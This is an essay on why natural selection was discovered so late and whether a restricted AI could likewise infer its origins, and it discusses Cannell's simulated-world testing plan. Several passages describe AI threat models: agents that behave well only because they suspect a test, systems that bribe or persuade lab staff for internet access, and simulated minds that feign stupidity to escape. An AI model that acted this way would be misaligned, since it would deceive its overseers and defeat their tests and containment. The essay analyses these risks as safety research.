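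Another missing concept fits the evidence better, namely that selection can create new forms. Kamözüt points out that many of Darwin's contemporaries accepted that nature removes the unfit, but denied that this could produce anything new. Richard Owen, the most prominent British anatomist of the time, considered six possible causes of species change, including natural selection, which he judged far too weak. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin published a hostile review of the *Origin* that summarized natural selection accurately enough for a textbook today. "So much of the theory of natural selection will hardly be denied," he wrote, but he argued that it could not make new species. In 1835 the naturalist Edward Blyth had even used selection to explain why species stay the same, since it removes unusual individuals.

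Jenkin and Blyth lacked the idea that selection accumulates. Each round changes the population from which the next round starts, so after enough rounds the population may contain animals unlike any in the original one. Their belief in blending inheritance made this harder to accept, because each improvement seemed bound to fade before the next arrived.

Animal breeding helped less than one might expect. As Kamözüt explains, breeders had changed their animals a great deal but had never made a new species. The further a breed moved from the original stock, the harder it became to change, and some of its young reverted to the old type. Many people took this as evidence that species can change only so much. The two discoverers of natural selection disagreed over whether breeding supported their theory. Wallace answered the breeding evidence in his 1858 essay by arguing that domestic animals are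 a poor guide to wild ones, while Darwin used them as his main analogy.

### Habits of mind

Small children often say that rivers exist so that boats can travel on them. This is teleological thinking, which explains a thing by a purpose it serves. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen thinks that people never outgrow it and educated adults only learn to suppress it. If she is right, these adults should fall back on it when they have no time to think.

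Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset tested this in 2009 by asking undergraduates to judge explanations as good or bad. Some students had no time limit, some had 5 seconds per statement, and some had 3.2 seconds. The students under time pressure accepted significantly more unscientific explanations that appealed to purpose, but were no worse at judging control statements.

In 2013 Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston published a harder test, which Jarrett (2012) had already summarised in *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors*. The researchers gave 100 one-sentence statements to 80 physical scientists from leading American universities. One was "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe." Scientists who had just over three seconds per statement accepted 29 percent of the purpose explanations, while those who could take their time accepted 15 percent.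 Time pressure barely changed their answers to other false statements. Students and members of the public accepted about half of the purpose explanations. Humanities academics did about as well as the scientists, which suggests that long education of any sort makes people less likely to accept such explanations and that scientific training adds little.

The pattern also appears outside Western and religious cultures. Rottman and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with Chinese adults and found that time pressure changed their accuracy by 14 percentage points on purpose explanations and 6 points on control statements. Schachner, Kelemen and colleagues found that Chinese children also prefer purpose explanations. Schooling seems to matter more than age. *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation* (Casler and Kelemen, 2008) reports that Romani adults in Romania with little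 schooling accepted more purpose explanations of non-living nature than their schooled peers did.

Roberts, Handley and Polito have since seriously challenged the time-pressure experiments in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* Their first study used 273 people recruited online. A limit of 3.2 seconds raised acceptance of purpose explanations from 38 to 55 percent, much as in earlier work. But it also raised acceptance of plainly false statements, such as that houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark, from 5 to 14 percent. Time pressure doubled the odds of accepting a purpose explanation and tripled the odds of accepting an ordinary falsehood. People in a hurry may simply agree to more false statements. A second study, with Australian undergraduates, gave similar results.

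Roberts and colleagues also measured people's response times when they had as long as they liked to answer. If rejecting a purpose explanation means suppressing a first impulse, it should take longer than accepting one, but the times were about the same (4.5 and 4.4 seconds). The usual rules for discarding careless answers removed 62 of 162 people from the hurried group but only 11 of 111 from the unhurried group, so the remaining groups were no longer similar. The people removed were on average worse at resisting intuitive wrong answers, so removing them may have made the effect of time pressure look smaller than it was.

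This criticism undermines the claim that adults secretly hold purpose-based beliefs and suppress them. But even with no time limit, people accepted 38 percent of the purpose explanations and only 5 percent of the other falsehoods, so such explanations do appeal to people. It is less clear what people mean by accepting them. In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin suggest that the answers may reflect attention to how living things relate to one another rather than a belief in design. Someone who agrees that trees make oxygen so that animals can breathe may just be thinking that animals need trees.

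Shtulman's own experiment is closer to the historical question. He gave a 30-question test to 42 high school and college students and three biologists, and told them to answer according to Darwin's theory whether or not they believed it. One task showed 25 outlines of moths, in a row of five for each of five dates in the nineteenth century, and asked participants to shade them to show the species growing darker. On Darwin's theory, each row should mix pale and dark moths, with more dark ones at later dates. Only 22 percent drew something like this. Another 47 percent drew all the moths darkening together, and the rest of the drawings were ambiguous. Another question described woodpeckers whose beaks were too short to reach their only food. More than a third of participants expected chicks to grow longer beaks than their parents because they needed them.

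Across the whole test, 19 people consistently reasoned as if a species changes as a unit. Fifteen had picked up phrases such as "survival of the fittest" and used them where they obviously applied, but otherwise reasoned like the first group. Only 11 consistently reasoned in terms of selection, including the three biologists. So 8 of 42 students understood the theory, although three quarters had said they were familiar with it. Kelemen (2012) cites many other studies in which, even after teaching, students still believed that animals have their traits because the traits are useful.

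Failing to understand a theory in class is different from failing to invent it. Shtulman's participants did better when the subject wasn't animals. When asked which explanation of a youth basketball team's improvement was most like Darwin's theory, 49 percent correctly chose that more people had tried out for the same number of places. People have misleading intuitions about physics too, and Shtulman notes that students' mistakes about motion resemble old theories of mechanics. Yet Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, long before Darwin published his theory. Thinking about purposes has also often helped biologists. William Harvey discovered the circulation of the blood partly by wondering what the valves in the veins were for. Darwin as a student admired William Paley's catalogue of organs that seemed well designed, and natural selection later explained how such organs arose.

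Habits of mind presumably changed little between Aristotle and Darwin. They may have made the idea harder to find in every century, but they cannot explain why five people found it within 65 years.

### Religion and the cost of dissent

Naturalists who contradicted scripture could get into trouble. In 1751 the theology faculty in Paris objected to parts of the Comte de Buffon's natural history, including his account of how the Earth formed, and he printed a retraction. The London surgeon William Lawrence argued in 1819 that human races had arisen through inherited variation, as breeds of farm animals do. Critics accused him of materialism, and he withdrew the book. When he tried to stop a pirated edition in 1822, a judge refused to protect his copyright because the book seemed to contradict scripture. Lawrence's career recovered, and he later became surgeon to Queen Victoria.

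Kamözüt argues that this danger had mostly passed by Darwin's time. Educated Christians in England commonly held that God acts through natural laws, and they did not mind if species had arisen by such a law. No respected geologist believed that the Earth was 6,000 years old. The publisher John Murray agreed to take the *Origin* before seeing the manuscript, and he printed 2,500 copies of *The Descent of Man*, twice the first printing of the *Origin*. The anonymity of *Vestiges* is weak evidence of danger, since Sedgwick also published his attack on it anonymously.

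Kamözüt writes about the 1840s and 1850s, and fear may well have silenced people in earlier centuries. But it can't have silenced the Greeks, who had no scripture on the subject and discussed the origin of animals openly. Genesis had no authority in imperial China either. Chinese breeders had developed fancy goldfish over many centuries, and Darwin reports in the *Origin* that he found the principle of selection clearly stated in an old Chinese encyclopaedia. As far as anyone knows, no Chinese author applied it to the origin of species.

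Religion may have delayed the discovery more by supplying an answer than by punishing people who proposed others. Someone who believes that God made each species has little reason to look for a natural process. Yet believers, including Hutton and Mendel, made several of the main contributions. The psychological evidence is also mixed. In Shtulman's study, participants who misunderstood natural selection believed in God more strongly than those who understood it (3.9 versus 2.3 on a five-point scale), but the two groups agreed almost equally that species have changed over time.

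### Few investigators and poor communication

For most of history, very few people studied animals and plants for their own sake. The word "scientist" dates only from the 1830s. Mayr thought that even then so few people worked in the field that Darwin felt he could safely wait twenty years before publishing. Kamözüt disagrees, pointing out that Owen and others were already working on the origin of species and that Darwin knew it. Each could be partly right, since the field could have been tiny by modern standards and still have had enough people in it to worry Darwin.

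People who did make progress often failed to reach the right readers. Matthew described natural selection in a book on timber for warships, Wells's paper appeared in a volume with his essays on vision and dew, and Hutton's chapter was part of a long work of philosophy. A naturalist looking for a theory of species would have had no reason to open any of them, so each discoverer had to start more or less from scratch.

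Reaching the right audience did not always help. Hardly anyone at the Linnean Society reacted to Darwin's and Wallace's papers in 1858. The society's president, Thomas Bell, reported that the year had brought no striking discovery that transformed a science.

A shortage of researchers also doesn't explain why physics came first, because there were few physicists in Newton's day. People paid astronomers for calendars, horoscopes and help with navigation, but medicine had also employed people to study living bodies since antiquity. A few physicians, such as Wells, came close to discovering natural selection.

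### Hindsight

Dawkins's puzzle arises only if natural selection is an easy idea. When the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley first read about it, he thought he had been stupid not to think of it himself. Darwin similarly wrote in his autobiography that he could not understand how he had overlooked the principle of divergence for so long, "except on the principle of Columbus and his egg". In the story, nobody at the table can make an egg stand on its end until Columbus cracks the shell slightly, after which anyone can do it.

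The discovery also looks harder in Darwin's notebooks than in his later account of reading Malthus. An article in The New York Review of Books describes the notebooks as recording a "creeping conviction" rather than a sudden triumph. A modern reader gets the finished argument in a paragraph. That reader already believes that the Earth is billions of years old and that genes do not blend, and so never faces the objections that led Jenkin to reject the theory. Even with these advantages, most of Shtulman's students misunderstood it. Dawkins himself asks why so many people still have difficulty grasping the idea, which is a reason to doubt that it was as simple as it looks.

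Newton's physics may also have been easier to discover in one respect, despite the mathematics, because it gives exact numbers. An astronomer will see within a few years that the planets aren't where a bad theory predicted, but a naturalist could hold a bad theory of species for life without meeting a fact that plainly refuted it. Natural selection yielded almost no exact predictions until Haldane and others supplied the mathematics in the 1920s.

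Hindsight explains why the delay is so surprising to people now. It does not explain any of the delay itself.

### Weighing the obstacles

The timing of the discovery is the best evidence about what was missing. Hutton, Wells, Matthew, Darwin and Wallace all described selection between 1794 and 1858, apparently without learning it from one another. If each discovery had been equally likely to fall in any year since Aristotle, the chance of all five falling in those 65 years would be about 1 in 45 million, so something other than the human brain must have changed.

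The change may have been partly that more people were looking. If half of all work on natural history between Aristotle and 1858 was done after 1794, the chance rises to 1 in 32. Historians have also searched Darwin's immediate predecessors far more thoroughly than medieval or Chinese authors, so they may have missed some earlier cases. But one would expect near-simultaneous discovery if people had lacked certain prerequisites and then several of them got these at about the same time.

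The prerequisites are harder to identify. Hutton wrote before Malthus, and Wells made no use of fossils. All five men came from Britain or worked there, and eighteenth-century British farmers had made improving livestock a well-known and profitable business. Hutton had been a farmer himself, Matthew grew fruit, and Wells and Darwin both argued from what breeders do. Wallace is the exception, since he distrusted comparisons between domestic breeding and nature.

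People had bred animals for thousands of years before Darwin. Plato's readers and Chinese goldfish keepers knew that breeding from the best animals improves the stock, and they could see that animals have more young than survive. They most likely didn't arrive at natural selection because they weren't asking how species change. Someone who thinks that species have always been as they are, or that a god made them so, doesn't need a process that changes them. By the 1830s, extinct animals and deep time had given naturalists a reason to ask. This would also explain why Hutton and Wells, who had the idea of selection, used it only to account for varieties within species.

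If this is right, missing observations delayed the discovery most, partly because they kept people from seeing the right question. The second largest cause was the failure to see that selection accumulates, which also did much to delay acceptance after the discovery. The small number of people involved and bad communication slowed everything. Religion probably lengthened the wait too, though the Greeks and Chinese show that the delay did not depend on it. Habits of mind probably also contributed, but they cannot explain why the wait ended when it did.

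Some of these obstacles would slow any reasoner in the same position, and others depend on human minds and societies, but most are a mix of the two.

| Obstacle | What any reasoner would face | What belongs to humans or their societies |
|---|---|---|
| Missing observations | Without fossils or a wide survey of species, there is little evidence for common descent | Europeans had few large collections before the eighteenth century |
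| Slowness of the process | Small changes are hard to tell from chance in a short record | Human lives and written history are short compared with the process |
| Missing concepts | Someone has to think of selection as cumulative, and no single observation shows it | People tend to treat species as having fixed natures |
| Habits of mind | Every reasoner starts with some assumptions, which may not suit the problem | People find purpose explanations of nature attractive |
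| Religion and the cost of dissent | A ready-made answer can stop a search | Churches and courts could punish authors |
| Few investigators and poor communication | Fewer attempts, or attempts that don't build on one another, take longer | Few people had the time to study nature, and some published where naturalists would not look |
| Hindsight | None, since it affects only those who look back | Later readers underestimate how hard the idea was |

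## The argument from human history to AI, premise by premise

Anyone who expects a restricted system to stay ignorant of its origins can build an argument on the human delay:

1. People before 1858 were intelligent, and a few of them were among the best thinkers who have ever lived.
2. The evidence for how their species came about lay all around them.
3. They still took thousands of years to work it out.
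4. A restricted system would stand to its own origins roughly as those people stood to theirs.
5. So a restricted system would probably stay ignorant of its origins for a long time too.

The first three steps are history, and the fourth applies that history to AI. No author seems to have made the argument in this form. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, has come closest, in a plan for testing AI systems before release.

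### Cannell's village genius

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell proposes raising AI agents in simulated worlds, which he calls simboxes. (LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment".) The agents would have brain-like designs and would gain their knowledge by living among other agents in these worlds. Human judges would watch them and score how well they treated the others. In the most elaborate worlds, one agent would end up with supreme magical powers and could either give up its own life to bring all the other agents back, or keep its power over the world and leave them dead.

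An agent that suspected it was being tested might choose generously just to pass. If it knew it was in a simulation and had read much of the internet, it might also talk its way out. Cannell therefore sets these simulated worlds in antiquity or in fantasy, where magic replaces technology and agents cannot build computers.

Cannell argues that such agents would be far less able than people are to discover that they live in a simulation. They would lack even the concepts the idea builds on, such as computation. Their senses would suit their own world, so an agent raised in a cartoon would have no more reason to believe in the real world than people have to believe in one with four dimensions of space. Intelligence would not make up for this. If John von Neumann or Albert Einstein had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato, and would more probably have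 been a farmer and been forgotten. People today know so much because they inherit what 100 billion earlier people learned, and Cannell would withhold that knowledge from untested AI systems.

Cannell does not mention natural selection here, and his agents would instead be discovering that their world is artificial. He also doesn't need the premise that the evidence was all around, because his village genius fails from having too little to work with, whereas Aristotle, in the five-step argument, fails despite having enough.

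In his notes, Cannell concedes that Plato vaguely anticipated the idea that the world is a simulation, and that the Gnostics believed in an early equivalent of it. (The Gnostics were religious groups of the first centuries AD, many of whom thought that a lesser god had made the material world.) But he answers that such beliefs were still billions of lifetimes away from helping anyone escape.

That answer deals well with escape but poorly with the test. Plato had no concept of computation, but he could still suspect that the visible world is an imitation, using only the image of prisoners in a cave who take the shadows of puppets for real things. An agent with the same suspicion could not get out of its world, but it might start to behave as if someone were watching. Cannell does worry about this in connection with religions that teach a final judgment.

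He also concedes that a superintelligent system with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of the outside world from a single short lifetime of observations. He thinks this would take about as much computing as all of human civilisation, and that the operators would notice. So he applies his argument to agents of roughly human ability and not much beyond.

### Objections to the plan

One commenter thought an advanced AI could easily guess that its computation was running inside another one. Cannell replied that agents without the concept of computation could not guess this.

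A second commenter described another way to reach the same suspicion, one that doesn't depend on computers. An agent notices that it can design and imagine things, and wonders whether something designed or imagined it. It then looks for another explanation of its existence, and grows more suspicious if it finds none inside its world. Humans found that physics and natural history could explain their existence without a designer, but a simulated agent might find no such explanation.

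Cannell mostly agreed, and called intelligent design an obvious hypothesis. He denied only that a single agent would quickly notice holes in the simulation. Given enough time, a large civilisation of agents might have a scientific revolution and conclude that the evidence favoured design. This is a large concession, because the agents' ignorance no longer depends only on missing concepts. It also depends on there being few agents, or on the operators stopping the simulation in time.

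*Blog post review* (2022), on the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that the AI safety researcher Nate Soares suggested an AI of human ability or better would be fairly sure whether it was in a simulation. It could check, for example, whether stock markets behaved like real ones and whether it could explain its own origin. The reviewer found this far-fetched, arguing that people cannot tell a fake market from a real one without experience of real ones, and that a simulated agent with no more computing power than a person would do little better. The reviewer also argued that people have never fully understood their own origins, that this isn't what makes them wonder about simulations, and that the designers could write a coherent origin story into the simulated world's magic.

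The reviewer is surely right about markets. Much of human history also supports the reviewer's view on origins, since most people were content with origin stories until geologists started to contradict them. But Cannell's agents would lack a source of evidence that people have, and this may matter. A human body is evidence of where humans came from, which is why Linnaeus could not find a good way to separate people from apes. Cannell explained in reply to the review that minds in a simbox would be separate from matter. An agent that dissected a body would find nothing that could do its thinking. This would hide the process that produced the agent, but it would also leave an obvious gap in any account the agent could give of itself.

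The reviewer's own worry was that agents in a small, poor world might be less ambitious than they would be in reality, so the test would miss the behaviour developers most need to see. But in a world that looked vast, an agent might try to build a computer the size of a planet and discover that it couldn't. The reviewer guessed that the simulation would shut down at that point. Cannell answered that the world's physics would not support computers anyway, and that computer games already generate enormous universes with little computation.

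Another commenter doubted that developers would build systems this way. The commenter expected them to train on huge amounts of text, most of it written after 1000 BC and full of information about programming computers and manipulating people. The system would then persuade or bribe somebody in the laboratory to connect it to the internet. Cannell replied that it could hardly do so without knowing what a laboratory or the internet was, and that developers who used such data would in effect be giving up on testing. He also thought that the language models of the time were of a type unlikely to reach human-level ability. So far the commenter has been right about what developers do, since the leading models of 2026 learn from vast amounts of modern text and nobody has trained one in a low-technology world.

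Cost is a further difficulty. A commenter pointed out that if developers can't use real text, they must generate a whole world's worth of experience instead. Cannell expected each agent to need the equivalent of about 20 years of experience, at first in a world not much more complex than the video game *Minecraft*. He reckoned that if a project takes N training runs to find a good design, doing those runs in simulation adds only one more, the final run on real data. That holds only if agents learn as well from a simple world as from the internet. The reviewer still thought the computing costs would probably make the approach uncompetitive.

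### The opposite argument

Human history supports an argument in the same form for the opposite expectation:

1. Nobody told people how their species came about.
2. They worked it out anyway from what they could observe.
3. A restricted system would stand to its own origins roughly as they stood to theirs.
4. So a restricted system would probably work out its origins too.

Both arguments could be sound, in which case the system would stay ignorant for a long time and then find out. But if the system's situation differs from humanity's, one argument may hold without the other. The reassuring argument still holds if the system has a harder task than people did, with less evidence or fewer colleagues, while the alarming one still holds if the system has an easier task, for instance because it reasons better. An actual restricted system would probably reason better than people did but have less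 evidence, so the differences don't clearly favor either argument.

Nobody taught humanity about its origins, but the people who discovered them learned from others. As a student in Edinburgh, Darwin heard the zoologist Robert Grant praise Lamarck's views on species change, and he later learned from Lyell, Malthus and many pigeon breeders. Cannell's agents might also get some teaching from outside their virtual world. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), an earlier version of his plan, allowed operators to influence their AIs through dreams or by occasionally playing minor characters. The 2022 version lets human-controlled figures guide the agents' early training. Any of these interventions could give the agents a clue to their origins.

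The second premise has a different weakness. Only a species that has discovered evolution can consider this argument, so the human discovery is weak evidence of how often reasoners discover their origins. The Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans and lived for hundreds of thousands of years, but they died out about 40,000 years ago, presumably without learning where they came from. One could reply that they had no writing and perhaps little language, but this would mean that the discovery takes more than a large brain, which is the reassuring argument's claim.

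### How much evidence people had

The reassuring argument depends on the claim that the evidence was all around us, which is only partly true. Any farmer could see the facts behind selection, but most of the best evidence for common descent was underground or overseas until about 1800.

If people took so long to discover their evolutionary origins because they lacked evidence, that suggests a developer can keep an AI system from discovering its own by withholding evidence, provided the developer really withholds it. If people had the evidence and still failed to see what it meant, the developer could be less strict, because a system might read a few stray facts about its origins and conclude nothing from them. Cannell's plan depends only on the first explanation, which is also much better supported.

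Breeding is the best support for the second premise, since breeders had the evidence in front of them for thousands of years. But they probably missed its meaning because they weren't asking how species change, and it is doubtful that an AI system would be equally incurious. Cannell thinks a generally intelligent agent probably needs some built-in drive to explore and to increase its influence. To measure how good his agents would be at inventing technology, he would also give them a system of magic to work out and reward those who understood it. Such agents would investigate how their world works much more than most Greek farmers did.

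### One reasoner or a whole civilisation

The reassuring argument combines the intelligence of individuals with the 2,200 years that civilisation took to discover natural selection. Newton was brilliant, but he lived for 84 years and worked on other things. The 2,200 years were spread across a long succession of people, most of whom never considered the question and few of whom could read what the others had written.

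In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope estimates that human culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than human genes do. He supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Most animals pass on only their genes, so all that learning disappears when they die. Humans also pass on some of what they learn by teaching and imitation, and Pope assumes that only one part in 10,000 survives. The figures are guesses, but they show why it matters so much whether a reasoner can build on what others have learned.

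Cannell's AI agents would have more to build on than his lone genius in a village in 400 BCE, who has almost nothing. To save memory, he would run between 100 and 1,000 agents on one cluster of chips and have them share most of their skills, concepts and memories. He would also put copies of the same mind into as many as 100 separate worlds. Each copy would then learn almost 100 times faster than expected, and experiences from the other worlds might reach it as dreams. An agent that took these dreams seriously would have evidence of other worlds.

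Cannell estimates that the 500 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, amount to about 5,000 years of human experience. The model gets the written results of many people's work in one place, though it doesn't live through those years or run any experiments. Matthew's book on timber and Wells's paper on skin colour could both be in its training data, whereas almost no naturalist before 1859 had read either.

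### What one case can show

Suppose humanity had the same small chance of discovering natural selection in every year after Aristotle. If the average wait is m years, the chance of waiting longer than t years is e^(−t/m). We can then ask which values of m are compatible with the actual wait of about 2,200 years.

If the average wait, m, were very short, a wait of at least 2,200 years would be surprising. Its probability is e^(−2,200/m), which equals 2.5 percent when m = 2,200/ln 40, or about 600 years. If m were very long, a discovery within 2,200 years would be surprising. Its probability is 1 − e^(−2,200/m), which equals 2.5 percent when m is about 87,000 years. So the 95 percent interval for the average wait runs from about 600 to 87,000 years.

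Suppose a developer wants a restricted system to stay ignorant of its origins for ten years, and the system searches exactly as well as humanity did. The chance that it finds out in that time is about 1 in 60 if the average wait is 600 years, and about 1 in 8,700 if the average is 87,000 years. Either chance might be acceptable, depending on what is at stake.

But the result depends heavily on the starting date. If we count from Malthus's essay, the wait was 60 years and the interval runs from about 16 to 2,400 years. At the short end, the chance of discovery within ten years is 46 percent. If we count from the first *Homo sapiens*, the interval runs from about 81,000 to 12 million years. The upper end is always about 146 times the lower one because the estimate uses only one observation.

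The assumption that the yearly chance of discovering selection was constant is also wrong. Five people described selection between 1794 and 1858, too close together for a constant chance, so the chance must have been far higher in 1850 than in 350 BC.

For most of the 2,200 years, people had no reason to look for a process that changes species. Once they had a reason, several of them found the process within a lifetime. An average over the whole span therefore doesn't describe any actual period. Developers can learn something from the long wait about AI systems that lack the prerequisites for discovering their origins, and from the short wait about systems that have them.

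### When an analogy carries weight

Pope and Byrnes have both criticised other comparisons between human evolution and AI, and their criticisms suggest a standard for this one.

Pope argues against the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often argue that human abilities leapt ahead in the same way, in a very short time by the standards of evolution. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. Animals had always lost what they learned when they died, so progress became much faster once culture let people keep some of it. AI developers don't train billions of short-lived learners and delete each one, so AI can't get the same speedup by starting to keep what was previously lost. Pope concludes that if the cause of the human leap is known, and AI development lacks that cause,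 the human leap is no evidence about AI.

To illustrate this, Pope imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode. An investigation finds that insane space clowns run the company and use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers still have to worry about fuel tanks exploding, but this company's cars give them no reason to think that cars in general tend to explode.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes objects to a different comparison, which holds that developers will produce AGI much as evolution produced the human brain. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Byrnes says this would require three things: an automatic outer process must search for an inner algorithm, the outer process must do most of the design work, and the inner algorithm must be intelligent without further help from the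 outer process. Byrnes expects at most two of these to hold, because people have always designed learning algorithms themselves. Similarly, engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics instead of breeding generations of random machines.

Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the program code that developers write, a person's learning during life to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. Engineers then take the place of evolution. If this comparison is right, the time humans took to discover evolution is little evidence of how long an AI system would take to discover its training, because the human counterpart of training is childhood. People knew about childhood long before Darwin because adults can watch children learn to talk. A restricted system might find its training harder to discover than humans find childhood,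 but only because it has no younger systems to watch.

Neither criticism directly refutes the argument from the human delay, because Pope and Byrnes write about how minds come to exist or gain abilities, while the delay concerns how minds learn of this. Two minds could have very different origins and still face the same difficulty in discovering them. But Pope's standard still applies, so the human delay is evidence about a restricted system only to the extent that the causes of the delay would also hold the system back.

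Applying Pope's strict rule requires knowing the cause. Nobody knows exactly how much each obstacle contributed to the delay before Darwin, so one cannot dismiss the human case as easily as the exploding cars. But one can still check the likely causes against particular systems. Cannell's agents would share the two that probably mattered most, since they would lack the observations and have no idea that repeated selection can build something new. They would not fear churches and courts unless somebody wrote that fear into their world.

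Unless its developers also removed biology, a language model trained on modern text without anything about AI would start with an idea that took humans 2,200 years to reach. Its training text would include Darwin and explain that many small rounds of selection can produce something as complicated as an eye without a designer. Jenkin could not accept this in 1867, even after reading the *Origin*. The model would still have to think of applying the idea to itself.

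## Whether faster thinking would shorten the search

People took 2,200 years to get from Aristotle's zoology to natural selection. A language model is trained on the equivalent of a large library, and its developers can run thousands of copies at once. If the human delay was mostly thinking time, a capable AI system might complete the same search in days.

But some of the delay was spent waiting for observations. Suppose people spent T years thinking and W years waiting. A reasoner that thinks k times faster would need T/k + W years. If 90 percent of the 2,200 years was thinking, surely an overestimate, a reasoner a thousand times faster would finish the 1,980 years of thought in about two years and still have to wait 220 years.

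Nobody can measure T and W, but Darwin's and Wallace's lives give some idea of them. Once Darwin accepted that species change, he took less than two years to reach natural selection, but he had already spent almost five years on the *Beagle*. Wallace collected animals for about eight years, first in the Amazon and then in the Malay Archipelago, before the idea came to him during a fever, and faster thinking would not have sped up either man's voyages.

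But once a specimen is in a museum and its description is in print, the next reasoner doesn't have to make the voyage. So W covers only observations that nobody has recorded yet or that the reasoner cannot get at. A restricted system that only reads has immediate access to the observations its developers left in its data and will never get the ones they took out, so for that system W isn't really a number of years.

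### A message from the stars

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people need far more observations than they should. *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the case with a short story about a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256 up or down. The changes can be read as ones and zeros, which form a grid of 4,194,304 bits over about seven weeks. Before the next grid comes ten years later, physicists and cryptographers conclude that the first may be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. By the fifth grid, they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

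Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein wasted nearly all the information that reached him. He claims that a superintelligence that reasoned ideally and had only a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. It would consider Einstein's theory alongside Newton's, though it might not prefer Einstein's.

Any reasoner can extract only a limited amount from data. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. Twenty bits are therefore enough, at best, to pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and a single frame of video contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky argues that this limit is far above anything people achieve. Reaching it would take something like Solomonoff induction, which needs infinite computing power.

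The people in the story also discover what they are. They become reasonably certain that their universe is a simulation running on a computer in the senders' world. They pretend to be stupid, talk the senders into giving them internet access, and have machines built there. All this takes half a billion years for them and three days for the senders, so they live about 60 billion times faster.

Observation matters more in this story than the moral suggests. After the first grid, two theories survive ten years of work by most of the planet's best minds. One is the five-dimensional space, and the other is that the grid encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells update according to fixed rules. The question is settled only when the second grid starts to arrive. Its first 128 bits, about two minutes of data, fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading automaton theories.

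### Two theories and one apple

When two theories fit all the available data equally well, philosophers say that the data underdetermine the choice between them. For example, suppose a camera in a closed room films an apple that someone has just let go. The apple falls 4.9 centimetres in the first tenth of a second and 19.6 centimetres in the first two tenths. One theory is that the room stands on a planet whose gravity pulls the apple down at 9.8 metres per second squared. The other is that the room is inside a rocket in empty space, and the floor accelerates up towards the apple at the same rate. Both theories predict exactly these distances.

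Probability theory shows why more thinking doesn't help. For theories A and B and data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The left side is the ratio of A's probability to B's after seeing the data, and the last factor is that ratio before seeing it. If both theories predict the data equally well, the middle factor is 1 and the ratio stays the same, however many frames the camera takes. The reasoner can still prefer the simpler theory, but it could have done that before seeing the data.

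Measuring the distance between two apples as they fall side by side would show whether the room is on a planet or in the rocket. On a planet, both apples fall towards its centre, so they move very slightly closer together, while in the rocket they stay the same distance apart. On Earth, two apples that start a metre apart and fall two metres end up closer by about a third of a thousandth of a millimetre. No webcam can detect that, so even a cleverer observer would need a better instrument.

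titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, used the rocket among other examples in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. Newton's theory holds that apples attract each other, but a video of two falling apples seems to show that they don't. At half a metre apart, two apples of 100 grams each would move towards each other by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds (titotal's own figure is ten times too small), and a light breeze pushes them billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the observer would have to assume an invisible object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Simpler explanations would look better, such as a floor that pulls on everything equally.

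Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal says, nobody does such an experiment by accident. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even more remote. Mercury's orbit turned by about 40 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicted, and observations during an eclipse showed that starlight bent slightly as it passed the Sun.

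The reply also includes a picture of an apple and one of some grass, with a challenge to work out how a superintelligence could get from them to general relativity. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that does not model general relativity. A reasoner that had confidently inferred Einstein's physics from them would have been wrong about its own world.

titotal is right about what the video can establish, and Yudkowsky had partly conceded this in advance by noting that a bit carries no information about anything with which it is uncorrelated. But titotal attacks a stronger claim than the one in the story, reading it to mean that the superintelligence would find general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky claimed only that it would come up as a hypothesis. That may be bad enough for a developer, since a mere suspicion could change how a system behaves in tests,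 as with Cannell's agents.

The debate applies quite well to natural history. Calves grow into cattle whether species are eternal or cattle descend from some earlier animal. An Athenian could have thought about this for centuries without finding a reason to prefer either theory, but mockingbirds that differ from island to island fit much better with descent. Faster thinking would have helped most with the idea of selection, which someone could have reached without the mockingbird evidence.

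### A century of work in four days

Someone who reads 300 words a minute, day and night, reads about 158 million words a year. At that rate, it would take some 1,650 years to read the 260 billion tokens used to train one language model, and 25,000 years to read the 4 trillion tokens in Šekrst's example. GPT-3's 500 billion tokens would take about 3,200 years, somewhat less than Cannell's estimate of 5,000, which implies a slower reader.

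Reading is only part of thinking. The best recent example of a long search is in mathematics. In September 2026 an AI system at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The system proved that it can, by showing that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make the fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time.

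According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the winning group had about 10,000 agents running at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the first ones launched. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 agent-years. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that long. The agents also wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, which would take someone more than 800 years to read without breaks.

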